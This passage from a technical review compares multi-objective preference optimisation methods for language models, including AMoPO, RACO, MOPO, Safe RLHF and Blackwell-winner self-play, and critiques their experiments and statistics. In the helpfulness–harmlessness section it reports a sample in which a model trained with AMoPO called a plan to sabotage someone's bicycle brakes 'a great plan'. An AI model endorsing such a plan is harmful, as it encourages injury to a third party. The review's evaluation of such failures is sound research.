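The weights $\alpha_k$ change during training. For each objective, AMoPO calculates the mean and variance of the model's token probabilities and draws a random number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It then converts the draws into positive weights that add up to one. Objectives on which the model is more confident tend to get more weight, but the effect is mild. With two objectives, draws of 0.5 and 0.7 give weights of 0.45 and 0.55.

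Liu, Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that AMoPO is still a weighted sum. Confidence is a questionable guide to an objective's importance, because an objective the model finds difficult may need more attention. Standard AMoPO also has no setting for a user's preferred trade-off. Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe the weighting step as interchangeable, and Chen and colleagues must have replaced or adapted it to compare AMoPO with RACO at chosen weights.

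Chen and colleagues left out methods that sample new responses during training because they didn't consider them directly comparable with training on a fixed dataset. Their experiments therefore don't compare RACO with self-play, GAPO or PAMA. They also don't include any version of MGDA. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested MGDA with separate DPO losses but didn't include CAGrad, so neither group's results show which correction works better. Adjusting gradients also isn't guaranteed to resolve conflicts between objectives. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) covers nine other algorithms, four of which work on gradients, and describes interference between objectives as "pervasive yet model-dependent".

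### Better summaries, or shorter ones?

The first experiments used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human annotators had chosen the better summary in each pair, and Chen and colleagues added a second objective, conciseness, by counting the shorter summary as the winner. The two objectives had opposite winners in 60% of pairs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with weights on quality from 0.2 to 0.8.

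They measured progress on 2,000 held-out pairs by how strongly each model favoured the winning summary:

$$m_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the winner and loser on objective $i$. With unequal weights, weighted-loss DPO and AMoPO generally improved the objective with the larger weight and worsened the other. RACO improved both. When the weight on quality was 0.8, all three methods improved Llama's quality margin, but only RACO also improved its margin for conciseness. RACO had the best front for both models.

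Under this measure, when the objectives disagree about a pair, the quality term is $\sigma(z)$ and the conciseness term is $\sigma(-z)$. These always sum to one, so no method can improve both on such a pair. If both margins rise, the model must have improved on the pairs where quality and conciseness agree.

At the start of training, weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on conciseness push the model at full strength on pairs where the objectives agree, and towards quality at a strength of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ where they disagree. Extra weight on conciseness strengthens the first push and weakens the second, so RACO may help by training less on conflicts that no policy can resolve. That would be useful, but it differs from finding compromises within conflicting pairs.

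The margins also measure only how the model ranks existing summaries, so a second experiment tested how well it writes new ones, with quality and faithfulness to the original post as the objectives. The trained models summarised 2,000 posts, and two automatic judges scored the summaries. RACO again had the better front, especially with very unequal weights. The judges were small models built on GPT-2 and BART, which are much older than the models they scored, so these results need confirmation from a stronger judge.

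### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The safety experiments used BeaverTails, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They first fine-tuned the base versions, which had no instruction tuning, on example answers. They scored the responses with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, and by these scores RACO had a better trade-off for all four models.

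GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's responses with those of each baseline, using instructions that put harmlessness before helpfulness. The table gives RACO's win rates for three weights on helpfulness:

| Model | Weighted DPO, 0.2 | Weighted DPO, 0.5 | Weighted DPO, 0.8 | AMoPO, 0.2 | AMoPO, 0.5 | AMoPO, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.9% | 50.6% | 53.0% | 78.9% | 59.0% | 66.3% |
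| Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.8% | 64.5% | 53.6% | 43.4% | 49.4% | 54.2% |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | 47.6% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 63.9% |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | 57.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 71.1% | 76.5% |

RACO won more than half of the comparisons in 18 of 24 cases. The six exceptions all come from Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct, at helpfulness weights of 0.2 or 0.5. These are the two models for which Chen and colleagues say that only RACO consistently balanced the objectives.

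Their explanation is that RACO was slightly less harmless at high harmlessness weights but much more helpful, and that the judge gave more credit for harmlessness. This fits the method, because the correction tends to protect helpfulness when helpfulness has a weight of 0.2. When helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, the correction tends to protect harmlessness instead, and RACO won in all eight cases. The win rates therefore partly reflect whether the correction and the judge favoured the same objective.

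Many of the differences are also too small to distinguish from a tie. Every percentage in the table matches a number of wins out of 83, with ties counted as half, so the judge probably saw only 83 prompts. With 83 prompts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Nine of RACO's wins exceed that margin, four of them with Gemma3-4B-Base, and none of its losses do. Against weighted-loss DPO, the comparison that isolates the correction, only three of the 12 results are clearly better than a tie.

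Chen and colleagues also give sample responses. In one example, a user tells versions of Gemma3-4B-Base trained with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 about a plan to break the brakes on another person's bicycle. AMoPO's model called it a great plan. The weighted-loss model advised against it but then suggested that the other person might not know how to repair brakes. RACO's model told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the person or reporting the problem. The example shows the kind of failure that a correction towards harmlessness might prevent, but a few selected responses cannot show how often it does so.

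### The effect of clipping and of the search radius

To test clipping separately, Chen and colleagues trained the summary models with RACO and with unclipped CAGrad. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, CAGrad gave a large correction weight to the less important objective. Clipping reduced this correction weight, and the margins for both objectives improved. The benefit was largest at these weights, whichever objective had the larger one. Clipping made little difference at equal weights, where it takes effect less often. Both versions use the same losses and the same starting gradient, so this is good evidence that the correction needs a limit.

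Chen and colleagues tried several values of the radius $c$ and chose 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for both base models. Weighted-loss DPO has no such setting, so tuning $c$ gave RACO an extra opportunity to fit each model.

For Qwen's summaries, changing the radius between 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 made little difference at quality weights of 0.5 and 0.8, although a larger radius slightly improved the quality margin and made the model more verbose. If the correction mainly protected the objective with less weight, a larger radius should have favoured conciseness when quality had a weight of 0.8. The clipped correction may therefore behave differently from what the simple two-parameter picture suggests, at least for this model.

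## Maximising one objective while keeping floors under the others

RACO follows the user's weights, but a developer may not know which weights to ask for. A requirement such as "as helpful as possible, and at least as harmless as the current model" specifies one objective to maximise, the *primary* objective, and a minimum, or *floor*, for each of the others, without using weights. Agnihotri and colleagues train models to meet such requirements with MOPO (Multi-Objective Preference Optimization), which appeared in 2025, with a revised version at ICML 2026.

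### The constrained problem

Let $p(\pi)$ be a policy's win rate on the primary objective and $q_k(\pi)$ its win rate on secondary objective $k$. Both are averages over comparisons with a fixed policy $\mu$, which wrote the opposing responses in the dataset. MOPO solves

$$\max_\pi\; p(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_k(\pi) \ge b_k \text{ for every } k$$

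where $b_k$ is the floor for objective $k$. The win rates come straight from preference labels, so MOPO needs no reward model. The opponent never changes, so this isn't self-play.

The solution is Pareto optimal if we count the KL penalty as part of the primary score. A policy that dominated it would also meet every floor and do at least as well on the primary score, so it would be a second solution, but the penalty ensures that there is only one. Agnihotri and colleagues prove a similar result only for floors above a level that depends on the Pareto front, a condition they describe as too conservative and say takes a lot of work to check. The argument here works for any floors that some policy can meet.

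### Multipliers are learned weights

To solve the problem, MOPO gives each floor a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda_k \ge 0$, which sets the price of falling short:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = p(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(b_k - q_k(\pi)\big)$$

The policy maximises this quantity and the multipliers minimise it. While the multipliers stay fixed, the terms $\lambda_k b_k$ are constants, so the policy simply maximises $p + \sum_k \lambda_k q_k$ minus the KL penalty. This is a weighted sum, and its solution has the same form as the first section's formula:

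$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ and $q_k(y)$ are the win rates of a single response, and the prompt is left out. With two objectives, a multiplier of 0.25 corresponds to weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The difference from an ordinary weighted sum is that the floors determine the weights. After each policy step, the multipliers change according to

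$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(b_k - q_k(\pi))\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the policy falls short on an objective, the weight on that objective rises. If the policy has room to spare, the weight falls, possibly to zero.

A second version, MOPO-LB, calculates the weight from the policy's margin above the floor, using $\lambda_k = s/\max(q_k - b_k,\, s^2)$, where $s$ is a small number that shrinks during training. At $s = 0.1$, the weight is 0.5 when the policy is 20 percentage points above the floor and 10 when it is at or below the floor. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee for their problem.

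### A floor of 4

The three responses that illustrated the limits of weighted sums also show the effect of a floor. P scores (10, 0), Q scores (0, 10) and R scores (4, 4). Suppose the first objective is primary, the second must average at least 4, and there is no KL penalty. The best policy answers P 60% of the time and Q 40% of the time, for average scores of (6, 4). Replacing part of this mixture with R would keep the second average at 4 but lower the first.

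The multiplier here is 1, which amounts to equal weights, so every mixture of P and Q has the same weighted score. The floor, rather than the weight, therefore determines how often to answer Q. With a floor of 7, the multiplier would still be 1 and Q's share would be 70%.

Finding this mixture by training is harder. The best response to the weighted sum is always P when the multiplier is below 1, which gives a second score of 0, and always Q when it is above 1, which gives a second score of 10. The policy therefore jumps between P and Q, and only its average over many rounds approaches the right mixture, much as in the self-play circle of A, B and C. A KL penalty removes the jumps. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$, the multiplier settles at about 0.96.

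| Rule | P | Q | R | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 4 on the average, no penalty | 60% | 40% | 0% | (6, 4) |
| Floor of 4 on the average, $\beta = 1$ | 56.1% | 37.4% | 6.5% | (5.87, 4) |
| Floor of 4 on every response | 0% | 0% | 100% | (4, 4) |

With the penalty, a developer who knew the final multiplier could use it as a fixed weight and get the same policy. But the weight would have to be very accurate if the penalty was weak. At $\beta = 0.1$ the right multiplier is 0.996, and a weight of 0.98 would cut Q's share to 12% and the second average to 1.2. With a floor, the developer doesn't have to search for the weight.

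### Allowing for errors in the win rates

The best policy in the example meets its floor exactly, with no margin. *Safety Game* (2025) proves that this is typical when an AI system mixes ready-made candidate answers under a limit on risk. Tiny errors in the scores can then change which mixture is best or push the chosen mixture over the limit. If it goes over the limit, the system falls back on a safe answer.

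MOPO faces the same problem because it estimates win rates from a finite dataset. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore apply the floor to a pessimistic estimate. For each secondary objective, they look for the distribution of responses that makes the estimated win rate as low as possible without moving more than a KL divergence of $\epsilon$ from the reference model. The result is

$$\max_{\chi \ge 0}\; -\chi \ln \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\rho(y)\,q_k(y \succ y')/\chi}\Big] - \chi\,\epsilon$$

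The average is over pairs in the data, and $\chi$ is a multiplier for the limit $\epsilon$. This takes less computation than the usual alternative of resampling the dataset many times and recalculating the win rates.

The allowance is large. Agnihotri and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.15$. If a policy identical to the reference wins half of its comparisons and each label is 0 or 1, the pessimistic estimate is only about 23%. The policy would have to win about 75% to satisfy a floor of 50%. The allowance also stays the same as the dataset grows, whereas a statistical margin of error would shrink.

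The practical loss also has a sign error, with a plus inside the exponential where the derivation has a minus. The plus sign gives the highest plausible win rate instead of the lowest, so the same policy would be counted as having a 77% win rate. If the training code follows the printed loss, the safeguard has the opposite of its intended effect.

### Turning the ratio into a model

The formula for $\rho$ gives the ideal policy's probabilities relative to the reference, but developers need a model that can write text. MOPO gets one by *weighted imitation*:

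$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\rho(y)\,\log\pi(y)\big]$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning in which each response counts in proportion to its ratio. In the example with $\beta = 1$, P would count 1.68 times, Q 1.12 times and R 0.19 times. Because the model learns by imitation, it cannot learn a good response that is missing from the data.

Agnihotri and colleagues' formula for the ratio contains a fixed factor of $e^{-1}$ instead of $1/Z$, because they leave out the condition that the probabilities sum to one. For a single prompt, this doesn't affect imitation, which depends only on relative weights, but it does affect the floors. With their penalty of 0.08 and all multipliers at zero, a response that wins half of its primary comparisons would have a ratio of about 190. The estimated secondary win rates would be far above 100%, so no floor could have an effect.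 An implementation has to normalise the ratios before it updates the multipliers.

### Floors that follow the policy

In theory the developer chooses the floors, but Agnihotri and colleagues say suitable values are unknown in practice, so MOPO resets them every 500 steps to 99.95% of the policy's recent win rates. Over their 10,000 training steps, this would let each secondary win rate fall by only about 1% in total, if the estimates were exact and every floor held.

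This changes the method's purpose from enforcing a chosen standard to improving the primary objective while keeping the others roughly where they were or better. That goal is sensible for a model that is already acceptable, but if the model starts out harmful, a floor just under its current harmlessness offers little protection.

Every 500 steps, MOPO also replaces the reference model with an earlier version of the policy, so no penalty directly keeps the model close to the original, as with SPPO.

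### Results for small and larger models

The synthetic tests used three possible responses and a uniform reference policy. When one response won on both objectives, MOPO learned to choose it. When two responses each won on a different objective and both beat the third, MOPO gave the two equal probability. A weighted sum with equal weights would do the same, so this test doesn't distinguish the two methods. In a third dataset, one response never appeared, and MOPO gave it less probability as the KL penalty became weaker.

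The first version of the paper reported results for a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The ICML version includes phi-1.5, which is the same size, and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Agnihotri and colleagues trained these models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and on summaries of Reddit posts, and scored the responses with separate reward models. The strongest baseline was PARM, which adapts a model's answers to weights that the user supplies.

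The experiments covered four tasks with two objectives each. MOPO with learned multipliers dominated PARM on two of the four tasks for phi-1.5, and on at least 12 of the 16 model-task pairs for the larger models. PARM dominated MOPO on three of all 20 pairs. Many of the gaps are only a few hundredths, similar to the variation between the five runs.

With three objectives, the results for the smallest model and for Zephyr-7B were:

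| Method | Helpful, phi-1.5 | Humorous, phi-1.5 | Harmless, phi-1.5 | Helpful, Zephyr | Humorous, Zephyr | Harmless, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | −0.04 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO-LB | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| MOPO, learned multipliers | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

For phi-1.5, PARM beat the version with learned multipliers on all three objectives, but MOPO-LB beat PARM. On the four larger models, the version with learned multipliers gave more humorous answers than PARM and usually more helpful ones, but always less harmless ones. Agnihotri and colleagues claim that MOPO's models "Pareto-dominate baselines", which is true of many comparisons but not all. Reward models built on GPT-2 scored helpfulness and harmlessness, using answers of at most 64 tokens.

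These scores measure reward, but the floors apply to win rates, so the scores don't show whether the floors were met. In a more direct test, with limits on average response length, the average stayed within the required range in every case, though individual answers could still fall outside it.

### Safe RLHF and the average

Dai and colleagues used the same approach two years earlier in Safe RLHF, with reward and cost scores instead of win rates. The cost model is trained on rankings and on annotators' labels of each response as safe or unsafe, based on 14 categories of harm. The training loss pushes the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. A limit of zero therefore corresponds to the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, a meaning that a limit on an ordinary reward lacks.

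Dai and colleagues first constrained every response to have a cost of at most zero. They then constrained the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that all possible responses are safe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for using the average.

A floor on the average and a floor on every response can lead to very different models. If the second objective in the example is harmlessness, the policy that meets the average floor still gives the most harmful answer six times in ten, which a floor on every response would rule out. Constraining the average cost has the same problem. If 90% of responses have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of −9, the average is zero even though 90% of responses are unsafe.

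Agnihotri and colleagues motivate MOPO with an example that uses the stricter kind of floor, selecting for each prompt the response with the highest first reward among those whose second reward meets the floor. In one of their two settings, both rewards are convex in the response, so maximising a weighted sum would select only extreme responses, whereas using a floor can select any response in between. But MOPO itself constrains average rewards, and a floor on the average would again favour a mixture of the extremes.

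A developer can get closer to the stricter floor by constraining the share of responses that meet it, rather than the average score. Suppose at least 95% of responses must score 4 or more on the second objective. The best policy in the example then answers R 95% of the time and P 5% of the time, for average scores of (4.3, 3.8). The same training method applies because the share is still an average, with each response counted as 1 if it meets the floor and 0 if it doesn't.

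Later work strengthens the constraint in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and aims for a limit that holds with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the RAD method constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes models with a separate constraint on each training example, but this limits the loss on those examples, not the harm in new responses.

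### When no policy can meet the floor

If the floor on the second objective in the example were 11, even a policy that always answered Q would fall short by 1, so the multiplier would rise after every step. The policy would end up always answering Q, and the primary objective would no longer affect its answers. Floors that can each be met alone can also be impossible to meet together, and a developer may not find this out until training fails.

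*Resilient* constrained learning avoids this by allowing shortfalls but penalising them. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes a version that lowers each floor by an amount $u_k \ge 0$ and adds a penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}u_k^2$. At the solution the multiplier equals $\gamma u_k$, so it no longer grows without limit.

With a floor of 11 and $\gamma = 0.2$, the best policy has average scores of (4, 6), so the second score is 5 points below the floor. The multiplier is again 1. However, $\gamma$ now determines the trade-off, so the developer must again choose a weight. The relaxation also weakens floors that the policy could have met. With the original floor of 4 and the same $\gamma$, the best policy always answers P, as it would with no floor. A safety floor would need a much larger $\gamma$.

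### Is a floor easier to justify than a weight?

Developers can state a floor before training and test afterwards whether the model meets it. A maximum length or a maximum share of unsafe answers means the same thing for every model, whereas the effect of a weight depends on the model, the data and the KL penalty. The multiplier also measures how much the primary score falls as the floor rises. In the example, raising the floor by one point lowers the primary score by one point. A developer who found a multiplier of 20 might decide that the floor was too strict.

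This advantage depends on the unit in which the floor is measured. MOPO's floors are win rates against the responses in the dataset, and winning half of the harmlessness comparisons means little if most of those responses are harmful. Safe RLHF's zero-cost limit is easier to interpret, but only if the cost model is accurate and the limit applies to something more informative than the average cost.

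A floor also gives no reward for improvement above the minimum. Once a model is well above its harmlessness floor, the multiplier falls to zero and training optimises only for helpfulness, as probably happened to Safe RLHF in the comparison with GAPO. A weighted sum would still reward safer answers.

The choice of primary objective also matters, because the method raises that objective's score as far as the floors allow. In the example, making the second objective primary and putting a floor of 4 on the first changes the average scores from (6, 4) to (4, 6). Floors work well when one quality has a clear minimum and another should be as high as possible. They are harder to justify when there is no good reason to choose one objective over the others as primary. In that case, a developer might prefer to set a target for all of them together.

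## Self-play with a separate win rate for each objective

A developer who doesn't want to single out one objective can set a joint target for the win rates on all of them. Bhatia and colleagues applied this idea to the comparison game that self-play uses. Each comparison has one result per criterion, so the payoff is a vector of win rates instead of a single number.

### When people prefer a mixture to both of its parts

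The motivating example is an imaginary survey about two driving policies for an autonomous car, A, which aims for comfort, and B, which aims for speed. Overall, 60% of people prefer A to B. Yet a majority prefers a third policy, R, which uses A half the time and B the other half, to each of them.

The ordinary comparison game cannot represent this, because a mixture's win rate in that game is an average of its components' win rates. R would win 50% of its comparisons against A when it used A and 40% when it used B, or 45% overall. No mixture of A and B could win more than half of its comparisons against A.

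Bhatia and colleagues suggest that people judge several criteria at once. A does badly on speed and B on comfort, while R is acceptable on both. The researchers therefore propose asking people about each criterion separately. Their theory assumes that averaging works for each criterion, but not for the overall preference.

### Target sets and the Blackwell winner

With $d$ options and $k$ criteria, the data form a *preference tensor*, a table of the probability that the first option in each pair beats the second on each criterion. Averaging over two policies' choices gives the vector $\mathbf{P}(\pi,\pi')$, which contains $\pi$'s win rate against $\pi'$ on each criterion.

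Ideally, one policy would be a von Neumann winner on every criterion. This is impossible if A always wins on comfort and B always wins on speed, because a policy that sometimes uses B then loses to A on comfort more often than it wins. The developer therefore chooses a *target set* $S$ of acceptable win-rate vectors. If the set contains a vector, it must also contain every vector that is at least as good on all criteria. The *Blackwell winner* is the policy whose win rates stay closest to this set against the worst opponent:

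$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\;\rho\big(\mathbf{P}(\pi,\pi'),\,S\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance from a vector to the nearest point of $S$. With one criterion and a target win rate of at least one half, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner.

Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the idea with two target sets. One requires a win rate of at least 40% on both criteria. The other requires at least 30% on each and a sum of at least 90%, so a low win rate on one criterion must be offset by a higher win rate on the other.

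We can apply both targets to an earlier example, in which response A beats response B in 90% of comparisons on helpfulness and B beats A in 80% on harmlessness. No policy meets the first target. The closest one answers with A 57% of the time and guarantees a win rate of about 33% on each criterion, which is 7 percentage points short. Any policy that answers with A between 50% and 67% of the time meets the second target, so the developer's choice of target determines whether there is one winner or many.

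### Why playing against a copy is no longer enough

In the ordinary game, the minimax theorem guarantees that a player does equally well whether it chooses its policy before or after its opponent. This guarantee fails when the payoff is a vector. Suppose option 1 always beats option 2 on the first criterion and always loses to it on the second, and the target is a win rate of at least one half on both criteria.

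If the opponent chooses first, the learner can copy its policy and win half of the comparisons on each criterion. Suppose instead that the learner chooses first and picks option 1 with probability $p$. An opponent that always picks option 1 limits the learner's win rate to $p/2$ on the first criterion, and one that always picks option 2 limits it to $(1-p)/2$ on the second. The learner can therefore guarantee a win rate of at most one quarter on both criteria, which it achieves at $p = 1/2$.

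Self-play works in the ordinary game because both players have the same options. Here, the opponent can in effect choose both a response and the criterion for comparison, while the learner chooses only a response. A copy of the learner is therefore a weaker opponent than the one the learner must face. A policy also wins exactly half of its comparisons with a copy of itself on every criterion, even if it is seriously weak on one of them.

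In 1956, David Blackwell addressed the failure of the minimax theorem by having the players play repeatedly. A target set is *approachable* if the learner can bring its average payoff over many rounds arbitrarily close to the set, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that a convex set is approachable exactly when the learner could reach it in a single round if it knew the opponent's policy in advance. In the example, the learner could do this by copying the opponent's policy, so the target is approachable.

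*An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) describes how to approach such a set. The learner finds the point in the set nearest to its average payoff so far and uses the direction to that point as weights for the next round. In the example, if its average win rates were 30% and 70%, the nearest point would be 50% and 70%, so all the weight would go to the first criterion and the learner would pick option 1. Each round uses a weighted sum, but the weights depend on how far each average win rate is below the nearest point, much as multipliers do when they enforce floors.

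This guarantee depends on reacting to the opponent, so a developer who deploys one fixed model doesn't get it. Bhatia and colleagues use the same example to show that sometimes no single policy can reach an approachable target. In ordinary self-play, the average of the policies from all rounds converges to the von Neumann winner. Here, averaging doesn't help, because the average is also a single policy and can guarantee at most one quarter. Bhatia and colleagues therefore define the Blackwell winner by its distance from the target in one round.

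### A winner that no weights select

The paper's first proposition shows that every weighting of the objectives has an equivalent target set. For weights $w$, this set is $S_w = \{\mathbf{r} : \sum_j w_j r_j \ge \tfrac12\}$, the vectors whose weighted win rate is at least one half. The von Neumann winner of the weighted game meets this target against every opponent, so it is also a Blackwell winner.

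The reverse is false, as the example with two opposed criteria shows. For a target win rate of one half on each criterion, with distance measured by the largest shortfall, the only Blackwell winner picks each option half the time. Maximising a weighted sum always selects option 1 if the first criterion has more than half of the weight, and option 2 if it has less. With equal weights, every policy wins half of its comparisons, so every policy is a von Neumann winner and the sum does not favour the balanced one.

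As with weighted rewards, a KL penalty breaks this tie. If the reference model picks each option half the time, equal weights lead to the Blackwell winner. If the reference model picks option 1 in 90% of cases, equal weights leave the policy at 90%. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$ for both players, a weight of 0.28 on the first criterion instead gives an even split. Some weighting can therefore produce the right policy, but the developer would have to know that policy to find the weight.

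### Computing the winner from comparisons

If the target set is convex, the worst-case distance is a convex function of the policy's probabilities. This is because the win rates are linear in those probabilities, the distance to a convex set is a convex function, and taking the maximum over opponents preserves convexity. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum. The algorithm also needs to check only opponents that always pick the same option.

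One of Bhatia and colleagues' algorithms multiplies each option's probability by a factor at every step, as SPPO does, and returns the average policy. The factor depends on the gap between the current win rates and their *projection*, the nearest point in the target set. A second algorithm needs only the distance to the set, but it takes more steps.

In practice, the win rates are estimates. The simplest approach is to count the wins for each pair and criterion, treat the results as exact, and solve the problem. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case distance, this takes a number of comparisons on the order of

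$$\frac{d^2 k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, when distance is measured by the largest shortfall. Doubling the number of options quadruples the cost, while doubling the number of criteria only doubles it. For the target of one half on every criterion, Bhatia and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Five options, five criteria and an error of 0.1 give a figure of 12,500.

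### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with five simulated driving policies:

- A kept to the right-hand lane and drove slowly.
- B kept to the left-hand lane and drove as fast as possible.
- C drove conservatively and avoided collisions.
- D steered towards other cars and obstacles.
- E preferred the centre lane and overtook when it could.

In the first phase, 50 people recruited online watched animations of the policies from above and compared all ten pairs. For each pair, they chose the car that was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and then the one they would rather ride in. C beat every other policy on the last question, so it was the overall von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the participants' own ratings of how much each criterion mattered.

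The researchers had fixed two target sets before collecting the data, and each produced a randomised policy. The first set had a separate minimum for each criterion, between 20% and 40%, and produced R1, a mixture of all five policies. The second set required at least 25% on every criterion and at least 90% for low aggression and low collision risk combined. It produced R2, which used E 65% of the time and C 31% of the time.

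The first-phase results explain R2's proportions. C alone misses the second target because it wins only 11% of speed comparisons against B, while E wins 32%. E alone misses the target because its two safety-related win rates against C add up to 86%. A mixture of only C and E meets both requirements if C's share is between about 29% and 33%. Maximising a weighted sum of the criteria would not normally produce such a mixture.

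In the second phase, 41 people compared R1 and R2 with the five original policies. Of these participants, 66% preferred R2 to C ($p = 0.0298$, one-sided), but only 29% preferred R1 to C. The main hypothesis was that *some* target set would produce a policy that beat C, so one success out of two was enough to support it. Correcting for two attempts would double the $p$-value to about 0.06.

R1 failed because it was only one of many Blackwell winners, and the first target gave no reason to prefer it to the others. In the first-phase results, policy E alone already met that target, as did many mixtures. In the second phase, 61% of participants preferred E to R1.

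R2's success is harder to explain. The theory assumes that a mixture's win rate on each criterion is the average of its parts' win rates. The table compares the win rates this predicts, calculated from the first phase, with the second-phase results against C.

| Win rate against C | R1, predicted | R1, observed | R2, predicted | R2, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 44% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
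| More predictable | 45% | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 47% | 76% | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 20% | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 44% | 32% | 45% | 59% |
| Overall preference | 40% | 29% | 42% | 66% |

R2 did much better than predicted on four of the five criteria, and R1 did much worse on the same four. With 50 people in the first phase and 41 in the second, each figure could easily be off by about 15 percentage points, but some of the gaps are too large for sampling error to explain. Averaging therefore seems to fail for individual criteria as well as for the overall preference. One possible reason is that these mixtures drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so in the longer scenes participants watched a single drive that could change style several times.

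The two phases also used different participants. The second group may have liked E more than the first group did, which would have helped R2 because it was mostly E. The second group never compared E with C directly, and it preferred R2 to E only 51% of the time. The study shows that people can prefer a randomised policy to the overall winner, but not that the randomisation or the separate criteria caused that preference.

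### From five driving policies to language models

A language model has too many possible responses to list. Even with 1,000 candidate responses to one prompt, two criteria and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 200 million comparisons. Training must therefore generalise from a few responses to the rest, and it also needs some way to find a strong opponent. In addition, the distance is convex in the response probabilities but not in a neural network's parameters. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about approachability and adds that widely deployed RLHF systems are not approachability algorithms.

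Choosing the target set is another difficulty. In the driving study, the results depended heavily on this choice, and Bhatia and colleagues left open whether developers could automate it. A complicated set would also require a projection at every training step.

The original motivation is also weaker for language models. In the driving study, participants saw a mixture as one drive. A judge that compares single responses sees either A or B, so the mixture's win rate is exactly the average of their win rates. The pattern in the imaginary survey could appear only if the judge compared many responses at once, such as a whole conversation in which the model changed its style.

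### PROSPER's single-player solution

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced PROSPER, which applies the Blackwell winner to language models. They first choose a target that needs no projection. If every criterion has the same minimum, and the distance is the largest shortfall, then minimising the distance means maximising the worst win rate. The minimum no longer appears in the problem, so the developer doesn't have to set it. However, the developer also can't give harmlessness more weight than humour unless someone adds separate minimums to the method.

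The opponent is the next problem. Training a second language model to exploit the first would be expensive, and an unrestricted opponent that could also choose the criterion might make every policy look bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty that keeps the opponent close to the reference model. The best opponent then has an exact formula, much like the best policy in the first section. It takes the reference model's responses and gives more weight to those that beat the current policy. Substituting this formula gives a score for each criterion $k$:

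$$V_k(\pi) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{-P_k(\pi\succ y')/\beta}\Big]$$

For a given prompt, $P_k(\pi\succ y')$ is the policy's win rate against response $y'$ on criterion $k$. The score lies between the policy's average win rate against the reference model and its lowest win rate against any of the reference model's responses. The score is closer to the lowest when $\beta$ is small and closer to the average when $\beta$ is large.

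For each prompt, PROSPER maximises the lowest of these scores. Zhang and colleagues call the policy that does this best, on average over prompts, the *maximum entropy Blackwell winner*. One training round works as follows:

1. The current policy and the reference model each generate responses to the prompt.
2. A judge compares them on each criterion, and PROSPER selects the criterion with the lowest score.
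3. Each response gets a value equal to its win rate on that criterion against the reference responses, with more weight on those that beat the current policy.
4. A squared loss, the same as REBEL's, fits the change in two responses' log-probabilities to the difference between their values.

In the example with two opposed criteria, suppose the reference model picks each option with probability 0.5, the current policy picks option 1 with probability 0.8, and $\beta = 1$. The scores are about 0.62 for the first criterion and 0.32 for the second, so PROSPER optimises the second. The opponent picks option 2 with probability 0.62. Against this opponent, option 1 wins 19% of comparisons on the second criterion and option 2 wins 69%, so training makes option 2 more likely.

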